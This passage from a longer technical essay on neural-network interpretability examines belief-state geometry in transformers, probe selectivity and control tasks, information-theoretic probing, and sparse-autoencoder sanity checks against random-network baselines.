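Regression can rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points, and here its target was the fractal. To check that the regression had not produced the fractal by itself, Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the Mess3 inputs and tested it on the rest, where the error was about the same. They also assigned the same set of beliefs to the wrong inputs, and the regression then put all the points at the centre of the triangle. So it could reproduce the fractal only when the activations corresponded to the beliefs.

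The shuffled control does not rule out a more ordinary explanation. The correct belief depends only on the letters, so a regression might approximate it from any layer with a rich enough record of recent letters, even if training built no representation of the belief. For Mess3, the growth of the fractal during training is evidence against this. The result for the second process is harder to explain this way, because its third bit is the parity of the first two, and no weighted sum of raw bits can give parity.

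One could also object that an experimenter can pick a hidden process to suit the result, since infinitely many hidden Markov processes generate exactly the same strings and their beliefs have different shapes. Shai and colleagues reply that every process has a minimal description in terms of the futures it makes likely, and that this description fixes the shape. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extends this to processes whose minimal description uses the mathematics of quantum theory, or something more general, and needs far fewer dimensions than any ordinary hidden Markov process that generates the same strings. Recurrent networks and transformers both learned the smaller description, with the same geometry, although nothing in training specified it. This is good evidence that the shape does not simply come from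 whatever process the experimenter wrote down.

The prediction also matters because it could have failed. Computational mechanics implies that an ideal predictor must have the information in the belief, but not that a weighted sum can read it. In 2024, Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly and has no linear representation of the beliefs. Finding one in trained transformers is therefore a discovery about training.

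### A fractal that nobody expected

Some later experiments did not use the regression target. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3. They analysed the activations with principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions in which activations vary most. They sometimes rotated the result slightly to line it up with the theory. The activations showed one fractal halfway through the layer, after the attention step, and a different one, the belief fractal, at the end.

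The explanation lies in how attention works. The belief update is a chain, in which each new belief depends on the one before. Attention looks at all the earlier letters at once and adds up a contribution from each, so it can't follow the chain. Piotrowski and colleagues asked what the best estimate would be under that restriction, and arrived at this:

P(state now) + Σ [P(state now, given one letter) − P(state now)]

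The restricted formula adds up a separate correction to the starting estimate for each letter seen so far. Each correction depends on how long ago the letter appeared, but not on the other letters. In a true update, a letter's effect also depends on the letters before it. With the matrices above, a first A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.52, from 0.33 to 0.85, but a second A raises it by only about 0.12. The points the restricted formula gives closely match the halfway fractal. The second half of the layer then turns that fractal into the correct one, though Piotrowski and colleagues have no equation for that step.

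The researchers found this second fractal before they explained it, so the match wasn't predicted in advance. But their formula also implies that if the process moves to each other state with probability x, attention to a letter should be multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back. With x = 0.15, the weights should fall off as 0.55, 0.30, 0.17, and the measured attention followed this pattern closely.

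When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative and the contributions have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head shouldn't be enough. Transformers with one head did predict worse on such processes and had an incomplete belief geometry, and adding a second head fixed both problems. This is stronger evidence than another good regression score, because the theory predicted where a network would fail and what would repair it. But the formula fits best when each state emits its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gets gradually worse outside that range. The 2024 version of Mess3, at 0.85, is well outside it.

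Another way to avoid a supplied target is to derive two rival predictions and see which one the network matches. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five three-state processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols. Nothing about a symbol shows that it has five parts. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked the five beliefs separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell to about 10. It should have been 135 if the network were tracking every combination. Counting dimensions requires no belief labels, so the result can't come from fitting to them. The experiment shares a limitation with Mess3, because each belief in these processes corresponds exactly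 to a next-symbol prediction.

### When reward fails to teach the state

All these networks learned by predicting the next symbol, which gave them feedback at every step. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) asked what happens when the only feedback is a reward at the end. The agent watches a string of symbols that drives a hidden automaton, such as the two-state one for parity. It chooses about half the symbols itself, and the rest are random. It earns a reward if the automaton finishes in an accepting state, for instance if the number of 1s is even. Because the agent sees every symbol, it could always work out the state exactly, so the experiments don't test beliefs under uncertainty.

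Allchin compared each agent's success with the best achievable, and used a linear probe to look for the automaton's state in the agent's activations. On parity, random play reaches 67% of the best possible success. An agent trained with a weak learning algorithm reached 66%, and the probe did barely better than always guessing the more common state. Agents trained with a stronger algorithm reached about 80%, but the probe still recovered only part of the state. The same recurrent network tracked the state perfectly when trained on it directly, so the network wasn't too small.

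In the parity automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Automata with this property are called permutation automata, and the transition table shows whether an automaton is one before any training. Allchin proposed the property as a warning sign that the probe would fail, and tested it on 153 new automata after checking that a network could represent each one's state. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. On the original 15 tasks, combining this property with a measure of how much control the agent has had ranked the hard and easy tasks perfectly. On the new automata, the second measure was little help, and the probe still failed on 30 of the 38 permutation automata that the measure marked as easy.

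The failures probably occurred because reward carries too little information about early choices. In parity, one later random bit makes an odd or even result equally likely, so the reward doesn't depend on the agent's earlier choices unless the agent already responds to later bits. More informative observations helped. On a task that required tracking a remainder after division by five, Allchin added a signal that revealed the state one time in ten. The probe's lead over the simplest guess rose from 14 to 38 percentage points, and to 47 when the agent also had to predict the signal.

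These results are consistent with the belief-state theory, which describes what a good predictor must represent. Most of the agents that lacked the state also did badly, and only 2 of the 106 reached at least 85% of the best possible success rate. But the results do limit the theory's use, because a researcher can derive the right structure for a task in advance and still not find it if the network never learned it in training.

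### Language models and ordinary text

The theory is much harder to test on language models, because nobody knows what hidden process, if any, generates ordinary text. Researchers have worked around this in several ways, each with some loss of realism or of control over the process.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with strings of 20,000 letters from 40 known hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear regression on the later activations recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

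Those scores are less impressive than they look. In one of the models, each activation has 4,096 numbers and the regression was fitted on only 1,000 positions, so testing it on other positions was essential. Balcells and colleagues also fed the models strings in which each letter depended only on the previous letter, or on nothing at all, and tried to read the beliefs that the full process would imply. For most of the processes, the scores were still surprisingly high.

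The more useful evidence is how much better the real process did than these substitutes, and how much better the activations did than next-letter probabilities alone. Under the theory, these gaps should be large for some processes and close to zero for others, including Mess3, and the measured gaps mostly varied as expected. Editing the belief directions also shifted the models' predictions, though the effect may come from the part of the belief that already determines the next letter. Balcells and colleagues accept that regression can find structure that isn't there, and that an analysis without belief labels would strengthen their case. They also chose processes that the models could predict well.

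In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a hidden process into the training text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Jerpelea arranged the eight directions in a ring, and the active direction occasionally changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new, small transformer to predict this text. Regression recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. The score was 0.41 for a transformer trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere, so only the small difference can come from learning the ring.

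Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, and the averages formed a ring in the right order, as predicted. But the ring could have been an artifact, because just after a change the activations still carry traces of the previous direction. That direction is always a neighbour, so the traces pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change in each document, the ring disappeared from the main axes of variation. A more specific search still found a weaker ring, and the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders. In both control transformers, the true order did not stand out. So there probably is a ring, but the first result was not good evidence for it.

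Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried the hardest case, an existing language model (Gemma-2-9B) and ordinary web text. With no known process to supply a target, Levinson searched the model's sparse-autoencoder dictionary for groups of items whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would. Thirteen groups qualified. If such a shape really holds a belief, a position inside it should predict the model's next word better than any single item in the group does. Five of the thirteen groups passed that test, at least for some positions, and so did none of three groups of random items. (One caption has a random group passing, but the figures beneath it don't.)

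Three random groups are too few for a firm comparison. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all three random ones would fail about 29% of the time. The random groups were also mostly larger, which gave the best single item more chances to win. Levinson also pushed the model towards particular corners and checked whether the text changed to match. Several random groups did about as well as the real ones. The group with the best result seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but its advantage in prediction held only near the corners, not in the interior, where a mixed belief should matter most. Levinson doesn't claim to have confirmed that any of these shapes is a belief, and thinks that would take text whose hidden state researchers can verify independently.

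## The objection that the probe supplies the answer

Balcells and colleagues could often read the beliefs for a hidden process from prompts that the process had not generated. Presumably the language models had stored information about recent letters, and the regression computed rough beliefs from it.

If a layer keeps a complete record of the input, a probe with enough capacity can learn to extract any property of the input from it, but the probe may have computed the property itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about his research, Hewitt compares such a layer to a camera. Training a neural network to classify a camera's pictures doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images. Other researchers had likened probes to thermometers, but Hewitt prefers to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on their materials.

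### Control tasks and selectivity

Memorising is the easiest way for a probe to supply an answer. Hewitt's post describes a toy language with three parts of speech and a layer that does not distinguish two of them. If the layer also records which word it is processing, a probe can memorise each word's part of speech and use that to separate the two. The probe's success would wrongly suggest that the layer distinguishes them.

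In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this. They fitted probes to ELMo, a language model from 2018, using English sentences in which every word had one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so every "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb.

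ELMo can't have learned the random tags in training, because nobody had made them up yet. But a probe can learn them by identifying the word from the activation and memorising its tag. The measure of interest is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
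| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorise. Most probes of this kind had hundreds of hidden units or more, but Hewitt and Liang found that ten were enough. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

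The results on the other task were harder to interpret. The probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word always pointed to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task. The extra 3.3 points might come from structure that the simpler probe couldn't extract or from memorising, and selectivity doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

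Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so the word may simply be easier to identify there. Hewitt and Liang say only that this reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

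The comparison also shows a weakness in the method, because control accuracy depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from a given layer as well as on how much the probe can memorise. The same kind of probe was used on both layers, yet its score on the random tags fell by six points between them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem with a probe that trains a prompt to make the language model itself produce the tag. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe the paper compared, although another experiment in the paper had suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

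Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original design to part-of-speech tagging, and Barez and colleagues recommend it in their 2026 survey. They describe it as assigning random labels to inputs, but omit the condition that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. If each occurrence had its own random label, memorising the training labels would not help on the test set, and every probe would score at chance.

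They also take high selectivity to show that a layer encodes the property. This goes too far, because selectivity can reveal that a probe memorised the labels but not that it computed the property itself. On a layer that only copies a long string of bits, a probe able to compute parity would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though the network had not computed parity.

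### The argument that activations add no information

Pimentel and his co-authors drew a more radical conclusion. In Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing falls on learning another. For a property T and activations R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

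H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Researchers can't calculate H(T | R) directly, but they can measure a probe's average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. A probability of one quarter, for instance, gives a loss of 2 bits. With perfect measurement, no probe's average loss can be lower than H(T | R), so every probe underestimates the mutual information, and a better probe underestimates it by less. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the answer in the activations.

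But the same framework leaves probing with very little to discover. Let S be the sentence that the network reads.

- The network computes R from S without adding anything random. Processing data can't create information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
- Two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, then, one could work backwards from R to S, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
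- The two quantities are therefore equal.

So the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this before running any experiment. The argument doesn't depend on what the network learned, and it applies equally to an untrained network if different inputs still produce different activations.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training. Selecting for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

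They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In English, uncertainty about parts of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but the gain was never more than about 12% of the original uncertainty.

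In Turkish, the loss on parts of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory the loss with BERT can't be higher, because BERT's activations determine which word is present, and the word determines its fastText numbers. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had too little data to learn how to convert the activations into those numbers. I think this result counts against mutual information as the goal of probing, since even their best probes were measuring how hard the information was to extract. They accept that networks may make information easier to extract and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

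*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes difficulty into account by measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe or learn the probe, so a probe that needs a long list of exceptions takes more bits than one with a short rule. According to the paper, this avoids having to tune the probe's size to make it selective.

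### What a limited observer can use

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt replies to the information argument by imagining three sealed boxes. Each box receives a logic puzzle that asks for yes-or-no values that make a long formula true. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

- The "gold" box prints a solution in ones and zeros whenever one exists.
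- The "unk" box prints the same solution in two nonsense words, "blep" and "fren". A coin flip decided which word means 1 when the box was made, and nobody outside knows the result.
- The "id" box prints a different serial number for each puzzle.

Measured by mutual information, the serial number is as good as a solution, because it identifies the puzzle and the puzzle determines the answer. But someone who has only the serial number still has to solve the puzzle. Someone with the "unk" box only has to learn what two words mean, which a simple probe could do from a few examples. Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like the "unk" box, and he proposes that a system knows whatever it makes easier to predict.

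Goedecke's mind-reader also supplies a decoding rule, but that rule contains the knowledge of German. Replacing two nonsense words with one and zero, by contrast, is trivial.

Xu and colleagues formalized the idea in 2020 as usable information. The researcher first chooses V, the set of predictors the observer may use, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is then the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when predicting a property Y from X. If V includes every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and the argument that activations add nothing applies again.

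To find out what the activations R add to a baseline B, one subtracts the loss with both from the loss with the baseline alone:

gain = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the parity example, the input is two random bits, and Y is whether the number of ones is odd. The baseline is the bits themselves. The activations come either from a layer that copies the bits or from p and q, the two units of the hand-written network in the first section. The table gives the lowest possible loss in each case.

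| Allowed predictors | Bits alone | Bits and copying layer | Bits and p, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Linear plus one ReLU unit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A linear observer with only the bits can do no better than guess the parity, so its loss is 1 bit. The copying layer doesn't reduce this loss, so its gain is zero. The units p and q reduce the loss to zero, so their gain is 1 bit. The gain therefore distinguishes a layer that has computed parity from one that hasn't, which mutual information cannot do.

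In the second row, the observer also has a ReLU unit, so it can work out parity directly from the bits. The gain from p and q is then zero, even though the network did compute the answer. The gain therefore shows whether the network did work that the chosen observer couldn't do itself. In a toy problem, a slightly better observer makes the gain disappear. For a large network, it may be impractical to train any probe that could repeat the work from the raw input, so the gain can stay above zero even when V includes fairly powerful observers.

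Including the baseline in both terms also matters. In Hewitt's example, a four-word sentence contains "record" twice, once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline that always gives a word its most common tag gets three words right. If a layer records the tag only when it is not the usual one, and otherwise outputs zeros, a probe on that layer alone gets one word right, so a simple comparison of scores puts the layer 50 points behind the baseline. A probe on the baseline and the layer together gets all four right, so the conditional comparison gives the layer a score of 25 points, for the one word that the baseline misses.

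One worry is that a network seems to "know" more whenever someone invents a better probe. Hewitt suggests treating any result as a lower bound on what the network knows. This makes sense for how well a probe can predict the property from the activations, but not for the gain over the baseline, because a better probe may also predict more from the baseline. In the parity table, the better probe reduces the gain from 1 bit to zero. So a gain means little unless the researcher says which predictors were allowed and what the baseline contained.

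### Controls for particular shortcuts

Word-by-word random tags suit one shortcut, memorising vocabulary. Several 2026 papers instead start from the shortcut most likely to work in their own experiment.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models work through questions step by step, and saved the activation for each token the models generated. They then inserted each activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.

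Earlier positions in the written reasoning produce recovering activations more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by reading only the position. To control for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but broke the match between labels and particular activations. They tested the probes only on new questions.

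The table shows their average results over 25 tasks. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Real labels | Labels shuffled within positions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The scores with shuffled labels are barely above chance, so position explains little of the probes' success. But a probe that detected easy questions would also beat this control, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and questions too. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, but one of them, on a causal judgement task, scored only 0.524, and its control happened to fall below chance, at about 0.48. Beating the control is therefore not enough if the probe itself has barely learned anything.

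Another approach is to build the best possible classifier from surface cues, then test whether the activations add anything. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this approach to benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. A probe that separates suspect questions from unseen ones might be detecting familiarity, or only differences in topic and style. Braun's surface classifier uses word embeddings from before the network's first layer, short runs of characters, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and statistics on how well an unrelated language model predicts the text.

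Subtracting this classifier's accuracy from the probe's can be a weak control when the classifier uses many surface features. Braun tested the subtraction on simulated data with no contamination, using a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate was 3% with 96 features and almost 99% with 1,200. The larger classifier had to learn many more weights from the same amount of data, so it did worse, and subtracting its lower score made the probe look better.

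Braun's solution was to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, since the surface score is the same for every layer and cancels out. But surface differences can themselves become easier or harder to read at later layers, so the method also needs an estimate of that pattern from questions the model has not seen. On real models, this estimate was very noisy. Accounting for the noise raised one result's p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the paper reports no evidence of contamination. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its warning about subtraction is useful well beyond this application.

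In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that their experiment doesn't need a control task. They asked language models how many times a letter appears in a word. The models did little better than guessing, yet linear probes could read the count from the models' activations for most letters. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorising words. Datta and colleagues add that the arbitrary number identifying a token does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

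They are right about the original control task, because a random label for each word would be impossible to predict for new words. The control score would be at chance, so selectivity would add nothing to ordinary accuracy. But a probe can use shortcuts other than memorising whole words. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, and a piece such as "ing" can occur in both training and test words even when the words differ. A classifier given word length and word pieces would be a useful comparison. The argument is stronger for their probes on single tokens, where no token appeared in both the training and test sets.

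### Should probes be linear?

Researchers usually defend linear probes as too simple to learn the task themselves. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for instance, cite Hewitt and Liang for this, but the 2019 results support only a weaker claim. Using a linear probe makes researchers less likely to mistake what the probe learned for what the model represents, but they still need a control. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe memorised enough random tags to score 71.2%. When they restricted its weight matrix to rank 10, which forces it to make all its decisions from ten weighted sums, that score fell to 64.0%, while accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.2 points.

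A better argument for linear probes is that later layers can easily extract anything a linear probe can read, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input. Pimentel and colleagues want researchers to use the best probe available, but they accept that simple probes may reveal whether information is structured so that the rest of the network can use it.

But this assumes the network stores the property along a direction that matches the researcher's label. That assumption failed for the colour labels in Othello and for Goldstein's hand-built transformer.

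I don't think we should rule out more capable probes. The Othello probe with a hidden layer did far better on the trained network than on the random one, and the probe's capacity can't explain that difference. But the probe couldn't show in what form the network stored the board.

It makes sense to run a linear probe and a more capable one against the same baseline, because they support different conclusions. If the more capable probe beats the baseline, the network has done some useful processing. If the linear probe does too, a single weighted sum can read the result. If only the more capable probe succeeds, the network may store the property nonlinearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong label, as happened with Othello.

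## The objection that design or chance supplies the structure

The Othello probe with a hidden layer survived the last objection because the same kind of probe did badly on a network with random weights. Simple probes need that comparison too, because a linear probe can read a property from the activations, without having to compute it, even when training did not put it there. The property may come instead from the way random layers transform their input, from structure in the input, or from the targets that designers chose to shape the network.

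Adding one unit with arbitrary weights to an untrained layer can be enough for a linear probe to read parity. For example, the layer might pass on two bits, x₁ and x₂, and add the unit r = ReLU(0.7x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5).

| x₁ | x₂ | r | 2x₁ + x₂ − 5r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column, the parity of the two bits, is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a linear probe can read it. By the measure in the previous section, this layer gains a full bit over the raw input, even though nobody trained it. Almost any weights would work, provided the unit is on for some of the four inputs and off for others. The parity of a long string would generally require many more random units, so chance explains simple properties better than complicated ones.

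### How a sparse autoencoder finds and labels features

The objection is stronger against methods that search for structure without a predefined target. The most widely used of these, the sparse autoencoder, is based on the superposition hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that a network can represent far more features than an activation has numbers by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time.

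The autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It converts an activation x into a long list of item strengths, z, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Each d is a direction in the learned dictionary, f is a function such as ReLU, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the strengths in z, which pushes most of them to zero. The TopK variant has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the activation has numbers.

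That can mean tens of thousands of items, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers instead show a language model the passages where an item is most active and ask it to describe the item. To test the description with a method called detection, a language model uses it to pick out the passages in which the item should be active. In another test, called fuzzing, the model is given the description and passages with some words marked, and it predicts whether the marked words activate the item. A high score means that the description fits the item, regardless of the item's origin.

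### Readable features in untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input. A third used the weights Pythia's developers saved before training.

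They also ran a control on the trained model, in which each word received fresh random noise as its embedding every time it appeared.

On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also much closer to each other for trained and random networks than either was to the control. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, where random networks scored relatively low.

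The control suggests that the scores depend on each word having a stable embedding, because its descriptions failed without one even though its weights were trained. A random layer that receives the same numbers for "river" every time will pass on some consistent trace of them. The autoencoder can find that trace, and "fires on the word river" is an easy description to write and check. Heap and colleagues similarly speculate that text is already a sparse mixture of features, and that random layers may preserve or even increase that sparsity.

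They did find a measure that separates the networks. For each item, they calculated how widely its activity spreads over different tokens (words or pieces of words):

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the item's activity that falls on token t. An item that fires on one token has an H of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has an H of 3 bits. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low. But a high H isn't enough by itself, because H was also high throughout the noise control, whose items were impossible to describe. Only the trained networks had items that were both easy to describe and, in later layers, spread over many words.

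### Random directions in the dictionary

Heap and colleagues randomised the network. Randomising the autoencoder instead tests whether its items are the ones the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a test on artificial data with a known answer.

For the artificial data, the researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders advantages, including settings that matched the data: a dictionary of 3,200 items and a target of 20 active items. They measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

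In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

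Rare features can't be the whole explanation, however. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none, and one matched only 3 of the 3,200. When so many directions share so few dimensions, an activation can be approximated in many ways without using the directions that made it. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active items, which makes fewer of these alternative approximations possible.

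Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so partly random autoencoders served as baselines. One kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate a dictionary item. The table compares their scores with those of fully trained autoencoders.

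| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are less random than their name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which in a space with thousands of dimensions leaves a lot of room to move towards something useful. The other two versions also learned whichever parts were not frozen. The results still show that good scores are weak evidence that a dictionary item is one of the network's own features, since an item can score well while staying close to a randomly drawn direction. They don't show that the language model's activations lack learned structure, because the model was fully trained in every case.

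### The dead salmon

Brain imaging had a similar problem. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose signal appeared to track the task. The cause was multiple comparisons. If a researcher tests 10,000 spots unrelated to the task and accepts any result with a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 500 spots will pass.

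*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In one example, 300 film reviews are run through a BERT network whose weights have been replaced with random ones, and many combinations of layer and direction are tested for a correlation with whether the review was favourable. Many combinations pass when there is no correction for the number of tests. A probe on the same random network also predicts sentiment better than guessing.

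A standard statistical correction removes the false correlations but would not help much with the probe. A review's words carry information about its sentiment, and a random network passes some of it on, which alone can raise the probe's score far above chance. The paper therefore proposes comparing the probe's score with scores from random networks rather than with chance.

The test has five steps:

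1. Choose a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record the result, T.
3. Build a number of randomised networks, B, that keep the architecture but destroy the computation in question.
4. Rerun the whole method on each one, including fitting a new probe, and record the same statistic.
5. Count the randomised networks that did at least as well as the trained one, and calculate p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

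Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 3 of 100 random networks do as well or better. Then p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the trained network as one more draw from the same group. If training made no difference to the statistic, the trained network's rank in the group would be random, so p would fall below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of random networks, but with 20 the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

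Testing several layers can produce a false positive, as in the dead salmon study. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT and divides the 5% threshold by 12 needs a p-value no higher than about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. The researcher can use fewer networks by comparing the accuracy of BERT's best layer with that of each random network's best layer, chosen in the same way.

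### What the test found in three familiar probes

The paper reports the test on three common probes, using 100 randomised networks for each. For sentiment, probes were fitted to averaged activations from 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from probes on the random networks, although the advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

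The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. This time the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers after them were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. At the last layer, the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random networks.

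These networks answer different questions because they keep different things. The table lists the main options.

| Change | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise every weight | Architecture and input | Did training contribute anything? |
| Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | Whatever the word embeddings contain | Did the later layers add anything? |
| Use a partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | When did the structure appear? |
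| Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | Is the structure tied to individual units? |
| Shuffle the labels | The activations | Could the probe do this well on any labels? |

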